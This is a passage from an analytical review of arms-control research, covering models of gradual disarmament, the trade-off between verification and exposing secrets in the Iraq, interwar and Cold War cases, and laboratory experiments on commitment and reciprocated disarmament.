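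Halving only just works. Just after the first mover's cut, the second side would get 0 by stopping and at most 0 by continuing, so any chance of the process breaking down makes stopping slightly better. If that chance is one in ten after each step, the reasoning used for the prisoner's dilemma implies that each side should keep at least 56 per cent of its remaining stock at each turn.

The 2017 test also allows empty threats. It assumes that a player who breaks the plan will suffer the worst punishment its opponent can inflict, even if punishing hurts the opponent too. The 2018 paper adds a stricter version in which players never use a weapon that harms themselves. Weapon y passes because using it does not harm its owner. If it did even slight harm, the second player could ignore the threat and keep x. Retaliation in a real war rarely leaves the retaliating side unharmed, so the stricter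 version seems the better guide.

### Steps that nobody can take back

Economists reached similar conclusions by studying public projects and trade. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) analyse two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. They give disarmament as an example, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild. Irreversibility helps because neither side can undo its cuts, but it also weakens punishment, because the injured side cannot rearm and can only withhold further steps. For that threat to work, some steps must always remain, so cooperation has to be gradual and can never quite be complete.

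Disarmament in small steps may stop well short of full disarmament. In one example, full cooperation is 1, and each player gains in proportion to the other's level, while its own level c lowers its payoff by c²/2. Each further step therefore lowers its payoff by more than the one before, as it would if a party gave up its least useful weapons first. Near level c, a small step lowers a player's payoff by c per unit, and the other player's reply raises it by 1 per unit, but one period later. If players value the next period at 80 per cent of the present one, steps are worth taking only until c reaches 0.8. The best path starts at 0.4 and climbs towards 0.8 without passing it.

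If costs and benefits are proportional, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation can get as close to complete as the players like. With those payoffs, Lockwood and Thomas's formula gives a fastest path on which each side keeps 1/(3d) of its remaining arms at every step, where d is the weight it puts on the next period. This is Deng and Conitzer's limit with d in place of 1 − δ, so impatience weakens the incentive to keep a promise just as the risk of the process breaking down does.

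A result in one of their footnotes is more troubling for civil wars. It concerns cases where much of the benefit arrives only when cooperation is complete. In their example, a player's gain from its partner's cooperation jumps from nearly 1 to 2 on completion, but the players never complete the process, however patient they are. Average payoffs approach 0.5, when completion would have brought 1.5. Having a single army may be a benefit of this kind, because a country still has two armies after each has shrunk by 95 per cent.

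Lockwood and Thomas also find that a little reversibility can help. If players can take back a small percentage of their cooperation, a cheater gains more, but the victim can also punish harder, and for small percentages the harsher punishment outweighs the extra gain. This supports arrangements such as Nepal's, where the Maoists locked up their weapons and kept the keys, as long as a side that was attacked could still reach its stored weapons.

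### Small first or small last?

The cuts in the 37 per cent schedule shrink from 63 percentage points to 23 and then 9. *Split it up to Create Incentives* (Martin and Schlag, 2019) also recommends steps that shrink over time, but for a different reason. It assumes that people will not break an agreement for a trivial gain. If a party would gain almost nothing by skipping the final step, it will take that step, and the plan can be built backwards from there. In the paper's example, a ferryman might not finish the crossing if his passenger pays in advance, and might never be paid if the passenger can pay after landing. The passenger should therefore pay at the dock, just before the ferryman opens the gate to let him off. Opening the gate takes the ferryman no effort and is worth a great deal to the passenger. Equal steps work badly because the last one is not credible if they are large, and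 there are more of them than necessary if they are small.

All of these models assume that each side knows what the other wants. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* drops that assumption and reaches the opposite conclusion about how to begin. Two partners, each unsure whether the other is trustworthy, decide together how much to put at stake. In the best arrangements, the stakes start small and grow. The partners' behavior soon reveals whether each is trustworthy, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

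Former enemies might combine the two kinds of advice by starting with small cuts to learn about each other, making the largest cuts in the middle, and ending with a step that gives up almost nothing. But small early cuts are weak evidence of sincerity, so the two sides might still not trust each other enough to make the large ones.

### Where the models stop applying

Fractional disarmament requires capabilities that can be divided into small parts, and rifles come close. Eight cuts, each leaving 37 per cent of the stock, would reduce the FARC's 7,132 registered weapons to two or three, and by then the last step is small enough for Martin and Schlag's argument to apply. A state with five nuclear warheads can't do this, because each warhead is a large step and the last may be worth more to it than the other four together. Even with rifles, giving up the same number each time can reduce a group's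 safety by very different amounts. If Walter is right that every group eventually reaches a point where it can no longer defend itself, one batch of guns will take it past that point, even if that batch looks like the others.

Knowledge is even harder to eliminate, because a party can hand over a weapon design, or the files of a trained AI model, for destruction and keep a copy. Nobody can show that the last copy is gone. The models assume that players cannot regain what they give up, and Deng and Conitzer's 2018 paper leaves rearmament to future research.

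These models also leave out imperfect observation, which may be their most serious gap. Guéron (2015), in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, studied two players who make irreversible contributions to a shared project, much as in Lockwood and Thomas's model. If they see each other's contributions perfectly, they can build up cooperation gradually. Guéron proved that if what they see includes any smooth random error, however small, neither ever contributes anything. Estimates of how much material a factory has made, or how many arms caches remain hidden, are closer to this kind of error than a count of rifles going into a container. So gradual disarmament may depend on choosing steps that inspectors can count exactly. Experiments can test whether people reason as strictly as these players do.

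Some proposals replace physical removal with promises. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) treats disarmament as a commitment not to take certain actions, which others can check afterwards by observing what happened. Two parties can make their promises conditional on each other, and a party that breaks its promise can be taken to court or lose its reputation. The paper looks for promises that leave every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have played the game, and shows that deciding whether such a promise exists is NP-complete, even if only one side disarms. Checking afterwards may be enough for two companies that agree not to use certain patents against each other, because the injured company will still be able to sue. It may not be enough for a rebel group that disarms because the army promised not to attack its camps, since the group would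 learn of the breach only when the attack began.

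## Monitoring that also exposes secrets: a model and its historical tests

Closer inspection could help uncover hidden arms caches and give earlier warnings, but an inspector who checks that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how many guards it has and where they stand. This problem is called the *transparency–security trade-off*, because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that make the inspected party easier to attack or outcompete. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to agreements that limit arms.

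Coe and Vaynman start from a puzzle like Fearon's about war. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and rivals could reach the same outcomes more cheaply by agreeing on limits. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can open its territory to inspectors, and they ask why states so often refuse.

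### How much detection is enough

In their model, state B can arm in secret and state A monitors it. In each period A proposes how to divide whatever the two are disputing. Under a deal, A offers B a better share than B could otherwise get, and B refrains from arming. If A catches B arming, the generous offers stop, and A may attack or build up its own forces. Whether B keeps its promise depends on seven quantities:

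- λ is the chance that B's secret arming succeeds within one period. A notices as soon as it does.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what an attempt costs B.
- δ is the weight on the next period, as in Powell's condition.
- W is what B could get from a conflict once it had the new weapons.
- V is what B gets if the deal collapses before then.
- S is the surplus, or how much more the two sides get in total with the deal than without it.

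A deal can hold B to its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating for one period, which is the chance of success times the improvement in its position, minus the cost of trying. The left side is B's expected loss. A can reward B with at most the whole surplus, because A would do better without a deal if it gave away more. B loses that reward if its arming succeeds, which ends the deal, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

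Suppose δ = 0.9, k = 0.1, S = 1 and W − V = 4. If λ is 0.1, B's expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.26. Its expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.09 + 0.81τ. For the loss to be at least as large as the gain, τ must be at least 0.17/0.81, or about 21 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for faster arming:

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period | Expected gain from cheating | Detection rate needed |
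|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 21% |
| 20% | 0.62 | 61% |
| 30% | 0.98 | No rate is high enough |

Doubling the speed of arming nearly triples the detection rate that A needs. The table holds S and V fixed to show the effect of speed alone, though in the full model they can also change with λ. The monitoring needed also depends on the size of the advantage. A total ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret bombs would change the balance of power more under a ban.

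If A's own spies and satellites can reach the required rate, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which B helps by admitting inspectors or reporting data.

### When access becomes dangerous

Opening up raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. Inspectors may include spies who choose targets for air strikes or recruit officers for a coup. An open deal therefore has to give A at least as much as A could get by using what it has learned to attack or outbuild B. The deal also has to leave B enough that B does not prefer to expel the inspectors and arm openly. The more the access would help A in a conflict, the larger the share A can demand, until too little remains for B.

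Suppose that access stops being safe for B when it is good enough to catch 40 per cent of attempts to arm. If arming is slow (λ = 0.1), any level of access that catches between 21 and 40 per cent is informative enough for A and safe enough for B. If arming is faster (λ = 0.2), A needs to catch 61 per cent, so no level of access meets both conditions.

If inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, B could keep opening up until A was satisfied. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and would never require perfect detection. The proof assumes that periods are short, so that B can't get far with arming before A can react. As the last row of the table shows, even certain detection is not enough in this example once λ exceeds about 28 per cent, because B is too likely to finish arming before A can respond. Complete openness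 may therefore fail to protect a party whose opponent can break out quickly.

States may also want secrecy when they are not hiding any cheating. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman note that without a deal, B keeps inspectors out even though A already knows B is arming, because secrecy helps B in a conflict. Refusing inspections is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what else inspectors would see. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are large, few and slow, and inspectors can check them without visiting military bases. Turning the material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at many bases and disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. A ban on that work would need far more intrusive inspections, which would harm a secretive state more than one whose newspapers already report on its army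 and economy.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Resolution 687 linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament and put the burden of proof on Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association. Iraq had to declare its programmes in full, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and UNSCOM, a special UN commission, had to verify its declarations.

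Other governments had good reason for suspicion. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards it hid parts of that programme and most of its work on biological weapons. The hidden work came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Iraq also still had the scientists to start again. In the model's terms, Iraq could arm quickly and gain a large advantage, and American intelligence was unlikely to detect this on its own, so only very intrusive inspections could have satisfied the United States.

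By 1996 Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, almost always at sensitive sites such as Saddam's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for keeping him alive. Inspectors who searched these places thoroughly would have learned how to reach him.

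Saddam had reason to fear this. The United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings of meetings, he and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime. UNSCOM's inspectors left at the end of 1998. The Security Council created a successor body a year later, but *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter, 2000) noted that efforts to resume inspections were still at an impasse. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons.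 They had little direct evidence but expected little from a country so skilled at concealment. The United States invaded the following year.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and there would have been no war. Their evidence that Saddam feared exposure is strong, but it does not support so strong a conclusion. Inspections were dangerous to him largely because the United States was already trying to remove him. Coe and Vaynman treat that campaign mainly as a way to end the weapons programmes. If the United States also wanted him gone for other reasons, proof that he had disarmed would not have saved him, and he faced a commitment problem that no inspection procedure could solve.

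Obstruction also carried little risk for Saddam. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), he learned early that if he delayed inspectors for an hour or two while his staff cleared a site, he risked only continued sanctions and very limited military strikes. The journal adds that he assumed the Americans must already know the true state of his programmes, and so may not have realized how guilty he looked.

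A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying would in principle avoid the trade-off. The FARC used such an arrangement when it told UN observers, but not the army, where its arms caches were. But UNSCOM was also a UN body, and Iraq had good reason not to trust it. A neutral inspector helps only if the inspected party believes its enemies can't learn what the inspector sees.

### Ships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

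The great powers limited their largest warships in the treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930), but they never agreed to limit their armies or air forces. The naval treaties did not provide for inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would somehow hear of any new one. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but that mattered little.

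Armies and air forces could grow much faster. Conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have kept track of this, since both Britain and France thought Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had worked. But Britain would not accept the same supervision. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had fallen, and its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

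In the model, a state fears that inspections will expose it to attack by the inspecting state. British ministers worried more about France, which Britain had promised at Locarno in 1925 to protect against Germany. Inspections would have shown France that the promise was worth little because Britain lacked the strength to act on it. Exposure can therefore undermine a state's guarantees to others as well as its own security.

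One rival explanation is that the powers limited the weapons they thought most useful for attack. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article gives reasons to doubt this. Negotiators discussed which weapons were offensive but never agreed on a definition, and each state described the weapons it relied on as defensive.

### Two pairs of Cold War negotiations

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles and bombers at their existing numbers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers and required no inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. This explains why the agreement limited launchers.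 They acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had reason to reject the freeze because it would have left the Soviets with fewer weapons than the United States.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives a different reason for the change. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its military missiles. By the early 1970s it kept the missiles in underground silos and launched larger, liquid-fuelled space rockets from well-known sites. On this account, the rockets had become easier to tell apart regardless of camera quality. Either way, each side could now check the other without sending inspectors.

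Satellites could not adequately monitor intermediate-range missiles, which were smaller and could be moved at night on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place, and the Soviet Union refused. As a treaty became more likely, American officials realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter plants that made stealth aircraft and radar. People called the American proposal the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

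Engineers then found a way for inspections to reveal less. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based intermediate-range missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, but permitted the SS-25, which was made at the same plant and had an identical first stage. Inspectors at the plant's gate could tell which missile was leaving by measuring its second stage with an X-ray scanner, without opening the canister. The treaty also allowed short-notice visits, but it did not let inspectors go wherever and whenever they chose, and both sides knew that some violations might go unnoticed.

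Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what inspectors would reveal. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. The political members outvoted him. They had come to think the military was hiding its own incompetence more than anything an enemy could exploit. The INF case is therefore a less clean test than it first appears, because Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off by what leaders believed, and leaders who want a treaty may persuade themselves that inspections are safe.

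### What the cases can show

Coe and Vaynman chose the three settings because they differ widely in period, weapons and the kinds of states involved. For Iraq and the interwar years, they considered almost every deal the parties might have made. There were too many in the Cold War to do the same, so they compared two failures with two later successes over similar weapons. They knew how each negotiation had ended when they selected and interpreted it, and they had few records of what Soviet leaders said in private.

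The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused, but the cases show that leaders recognized it and sometimes rejected inspections because of it. To learn how often the trade-off was the main obstacle, researchers would need to compare many failed negotiations while allowing for other causes, such as unequal power.

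### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe extend the argument from particular negotiations to whole technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. They also ask how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see. They apply both tests to 24 technologies, some in more than one period, which gives 29 episodes:

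| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970. Few obstacles to a deal. | 16 episodes, including warships and armoured vehicles. Deals rely on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Deals may need intrusive inspections, but states can often accept them. | 5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". |

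The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have shown what each craft could do, but the Reagan administration told Congress that the information they revealed could create an unacceptable risk.

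Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses and is usually kept separate from the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but they mentioned no risk to their wider defences. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

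Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. The pattern supports their theory, but it rests on only five dead-zone episodes and on their own judgements about each technology. Several other episodes, including hypersonic vehicles and early firearms, provide no clear test. Worsening superpower relations may also have contributed to the failures of the anti-satellite talks.

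*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tried to measure verification across 31 agreements. They did the work during a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, scoring each agreement out of 100 on six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest with 58.69, New START scored 56.84, and the INF Treaty scored 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored only 13.97 points more than those on low-risk ones.

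Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, since both superpowers could demand strict checks of each other. The scores depend partly on weights the team chose, and they describe what treaties provide for, not the chance of catching a cheat. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17.35, although even the Soviet Union accepted inspections under it while refusing them at home. Few military secrets were at risk in Antarctica. The scores cover only signed agreements, so they cannot show why other negotiations failed.

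### The objection from domestic politics

Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that how much verification an agreement needs is a political question. In the 1960s, American supporters of limited arms control considered verification "adequate" if it could deter or detect militarily significant violations in time to prevent damage to national security. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification because it believed even low-level cheating might help the Soviet Union. This was close to the "foolproof" standard that opponents of arms control had set in the first decade of the Cold War. Some of Reagan's officials asked for on-site inspections because they were confident that Soviet leaders would never accept them.

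People who oppose any limit can always demand slightly more certainty than monitors can provide. When the US Senate debated a ban on all nuclear tests in 1999, much of the argument was about whether other countries could test in secret. But Gallagher reports that some opponents privately wanted the United States to be free to test again. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, found that people had also misused technical arguments for political ends during the 1982 to 1990 talks on limiting nuclear tests.

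Coe and Vaynman reply that these disputes are hard to settle only because inspections expose secrets. Otherwise each government could accept as much monitoring as the other side's most suspicious faction wanted. This is a good answer to sceptics who sincerely fear cheating, but it is less convincing about people who want no limits at all, since they would look for another objection. Coe and Vaynman argue that even those who want military superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement, but the rival would have to agree to give up its chance of catching up.

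The test-ban talks of 1963 show how the two explanations can work together. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that neither figure came from technical experts. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections. Fear of spying helps explain why that part of the ban was difficult, but it can't explain why two governments that had accepted some inspections failed to agree on a number.

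Gallagher's earlier work, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), also allows for both explanations. It traced failed talks partly to forms of verification that encouraged cheating or spying, and partly to opponents who exploited those difficulties to block an agreement.

A state can test whether a demand for inspections is sincere by accepting it. In 1987 the United States asked only to station inspectors at the gates of missile factories, and Soviet negotiators offered to let them inside. The offer may have been partly a bluff, but it removed the easiest excuse for refusing a treaty. The United States kept to the narrower inspections, which also protected its own factories, and signed.

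## Laboratory experiments on commitment and gradual trust

The models assume that people look ahead to the last move and care only about their own payoff. Experimenters can test these assumptions by paying people to play similar games with known payoffs. It is easier to tell what caused a difference in behaviour in these games than in real wars.

### Fighting before power shifts

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested whether people fight when they expect to become weaker. Seventy-two students played in pairs in 2009. One player offered a share of $1 to the other, who could accept or fight. Fighting cost each of them 20 cents, and the winner took the whole dollar in that period and every later one. The player who received the offer had a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first period but only 30 per cent after that. A random draw decided whether each period would be followed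 by another, with a 30 per cent chance of continuing for half the students and 70 per cent for the rest.

In this game, a longer future should make players more likely to fight, although people usually cooperate more when they expect to meet again. If the game will probably end soon, the declining player can expect 80 cents from fighting at once and up to $1.07 from settling, so a generous first offer can prevent a fight. If the game will probably continue, the declining player can expect $2.13 from fighting and at most $1.56 from settling, even if the first offer is the whole dollar, because the stronger opponent will later offer only 24 cents a period.

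The students played against a series of partners and then repeated the exercise. The first time, the two groups rejected about the same share of first-period offers. The second time, students facing a long future rejected 63 per cent and the others 51 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The gap was much clearer for offers of at least 70 cents, where the rejection rates were 61 and 35 per cent. In theory, students facing a long future should have rejected every offer, and the others should have accepted any offer of about 73 cents or more.

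In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied the broken promise more directly, with students in Nanjing. In each of the game's two stages, a rising player decides how to divide 10 tokens, and a declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second.

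Fighting at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can hand over only 10 in the first stage, and nothing enforces a promise about the second. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, with 40 to 80 students playing each version:

| Version of the game | Value of fighting at once | Theory predicts | Declining players fought at once |
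|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift in power (70% to 30%) | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promise about the second stage | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat before each game | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | War | 71.8% |

In the basic game, the rising player's announced plan for the second stage had no measurable effect on whether the declining player fought. Making the promise binding helped, but less than one might expect given that the computer carried it out automatically, which no real guarantor can match. Part of the reason is that many promises were too small. In 42 per cent of cases the rising player offered fewer than 11 tokens in total, and the declining player fought in 60 per cent of those cases. When the total was 11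 or more, the declining player fought 32 per cent of the time.

In theory, the side that can bind itself should benefit most, because it avoids a war it would probably lose. In the experiment, rising players earned about the same with binding promises as without them, because some offered more than they needed to. Declining players' average earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens when promises were binding.

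The basic game is a weak test of whether people respond to the commitment problem, because the rising player's best offer is only one token, or about three US cents, less than the declining player's average payoff from fighting. A cautious player might sensibly prefer 10 tokens for certain to a gamble worth 11 on average. The versions with different fighting costs give a clearer result. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, 65 per cent of declining players still fought if the cost of fighting was low, but only 8 per cent did if it was high.

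In the bargaining models, private information was the main rival to the commitment problem as an explanation for war. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) tested the two causes separately and found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. That fits the argument that uncertainty alone can't explain long civil wars, though it doesn't show that uncertainty is harmless when power is stable.

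### The cost of staying armed

In these games, power shifts regardless of what the players do, and the declining side can only accept an offer or fight. A rebel group can also make peace and keep its weapons. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested how attractive this option is when arms are expensive.

Seventy-two students in Los Angeles played in pairs for 100 points a round. If both chose to settle, each got 50 points and paid 30 for arms, leaving 20 in every round. If either chose conflict, a random draw picked the winner. In the first round the winner got 40 points and the loser lost 30. After that, the winner got all 100 points each round without paying for arms, and the loser got nothing.

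| Chance of each further round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from conflict | Players choosing conflict | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Neither player in this experiment was growing stronger or weaker, and neither had private information. The prospect of paying for arms indefinitely was enough to make most players choose conflict. This supports Powell's argument that an armed peace can cost more than a war. It also suggests that parties who are afraid to disarm may not be able to stay both armed and at peace for long. But McBride and Skaperdas did not let players disarm together, so their experiment cannot show how many would have risked disarming to avoid the costs of both arms and conflict.

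Peace was also fragile because either player could end it alone. In games with only one round, players chose to settle nearly three-quarters of the time, but only about half the pairs settled.

### Osgood's proposal and the missile game

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the superpowers to start disarming without first agreeing on terms. One side would announce a small reduction, carry it out on schedule and invite the other to respond in kind. If the other side did, the next reduction could be larger. If it took advantage instead, the first side would retaliate in proportion and then try again. The first side would keep enough weapons throughout to deter an attack. Osgood called this *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT. It is meant to get around the trust bottleneck by having one side take a risk it can tolerate.

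In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues used a game that shows what happens when one player makes such a move but cannot announce it. They paired 128 male students, who could not see or talk to their partners. In each of 55 plays, each player chose how many of his 20 tokens to convert from missiles to factories. For each token he converted, he lost one unit and his partner gained two. If both converted everything, each gained 20 units. If one converted everything and the other nothing, the first lost 20 and the second gained 40. After each play, both players learned from a note what the other had done.

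Most pairs settled into a pattern. By the last five plays, 26 of the 64 pairs were converting nearly all their missiles, 17 were converting almost none, and the other 21 fell in between. Half the pairs saw pictures of missiles and factories and the rest had plain tokens, but the pictures did not affect how many pairs ended up cooperating. A player's support for international cooperation, as measured by a questionnaire, made no difference either. One active advocate of disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense because he enjoyed the challenge of the game.

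In 14 pairs, only one of the two players converted more than half his tokens over the first five plays. Ten of those pairs ended up cooperating, compared with 16 of the other 50. Generous early moves therefore did not usually lead to lasting exploitation, but the partner had to respond soon. In the pairs that ended up fully armed, players who made large early conversions got nothing in return and mostly stopped. Few of the in-between pairs made such moves in the first five plays. Many did in plays six to ten, but usually only one player made them. If both players made a large conversion in the same play even once early on, the pair was likely to end up cooperating.

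These figures do not prove that generosity caused cooperation, since players who started generously may also have been the kind who respond well to others. Still, they suggest why Osgood wanted each step announced. One student said he at first thought his partner stupid for letting him win, and only later realized that the partner was inviting him to convert more so that both could gain.

Using a programmed partner avoids the self-selection of generous players. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 people play 30 rounds against a simulated player that cooperated half the time in the first ten. In the next ten, it either continued this way or followed a version of Osgood's plan, in which it announced conciliatory moves, made them and sometimes retaliated. Some participants chose before the simulated player, some after it and some at the same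 time, so how exposed they were also varied.

Osgood's plan is right to include retaliation, because in most games of this kind people exploit a partner who cooperates unconditionally. Santa Barbara (1972) compared the strategies of real pairs across several games and found that the pairs who reached a high level of cooperation combined cooperative signals with firmness. A party that has already handed in its weapons can still send such signals, but it has few ways left to be firm.

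### Twenty small moves

Pilisuk and colleagues also tried a slower version of the missile game. Each play had twenty moves, and a player could turn over at most two tokens per move. Half the pairs began with 15 slow plays then switched to 40 fast ones, while the others did the reverse. Pairs that began with the slow version were significantly more likely to end up cooperating, even though the payoffs were identical.

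This result appears to support disarming in small steps, but it does not test the models in which each side sees the other's last step before taking its own, because players saw only their partner's final total and could take back earlier conversions before then. Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower pace gave people time to rethink the game before a pattern set in. They also suggested a more mundane explanation, that everyone started fully armed and twenty chances to convert something are harder to resist than one. Negotiators might still conclude that the early exchanges deserve more time than the later ones.

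### Where people depart from the models

Backward induction rules out cooperation at a known last step. Rising players in the basic Nanjing game came close to that prediction, offering an average of less than half a token out of 10 once the declining player had let the first stage pass.

Talking changed this for some pairs. Many agreed to split the tokens equally in both stages, which required the rising player to hand over 5 tokens when the declining player could no longer gain by fighting. Declining players seem to have expected rising players to do so. They rejected a first-stage offer of 5 tokens only 31 per cent of the time after chatting, compared with 66 per cent in the basic game. The players were anonymous students with a few cents at stake, but their promises still had some effect, which the models leave out.

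People also punish when doing so lowers their own payoff. In the basic game, 11 per cent of declining players who had accepted the first offer fought in the second stage, although fighting at that point was never profitable. Almost all of them had been offered less than half the total. Deng and Conitzer's stricter disarmament model rules out such retaliation, so it may underestimate how much a wronged party can deter.

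Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues in which a non-binding coin toss reduced conflict, even though the bargaining models imply that a loser who is still armed will ignore the result. Abbink and colleagues also cite an experiment in which side payments, by contrast, reduced conflict only when they were binding.

Less encouragingly, some players fought even when theory predicted peace. In the Nanjing game with the smaller shift in power, 41 per cent of declining players fought at once. In Los Angeles, players chose conflict 27 per cent of the time when there was only one round and the expected payoff from conflict was only a quarter of that from settling. Removing the commitment problem therefore did not guarantee peace, even with simple rules and complete information.

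### Hidden weapons, divided leaders and destruction

In the missile game, both players knew exactly how far the other had disarmed, so neither had to worry about hidden weapons. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, made the game more realistic by letting players ask to inspect each other's armaments before the move that decided their payoffs, and letting them refuse such requests. Players could also launch a "sudden death" surprise attack. This design simulates the vulnerability window, but the inspector and the inspected are still two individuals with known choices.

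Armed groups and governments have factions, and a commander may keep fighting after his leader has signed. Pilisuk and colleagues mention early results suggesting that teams of three cooperated more after talking among themselves. But those teammates shared a payoff, while a rebel leader and a local commander may gain from different outcomes.

The fear of destruction is the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. McBride and Skaperdas gave their students extra points at the start so that nobody could go bankrupt, and Abbink and colleagues gave theirs 5 tokens a round to cover any loss. Both precautions are sensible, but they remove the possibility that most worries a party about to disarm. Higher stakes would make both fighting and disarming more frightening, so it is hard to say whether real leaders would fight more or less often than these students did. The differences between versions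 of a game are a better guide than the percentages themselves.

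## Statistical studies of civil-war settlements and outside guarantees

Civil wars have the stakes that laboratory games lack, but outside powers don't choose at random which settlements to guarantee, so a settlement that held with foreign troops nearby might have held without them. Political scientists have tried to get around this problem by comparing as many wars as they can.

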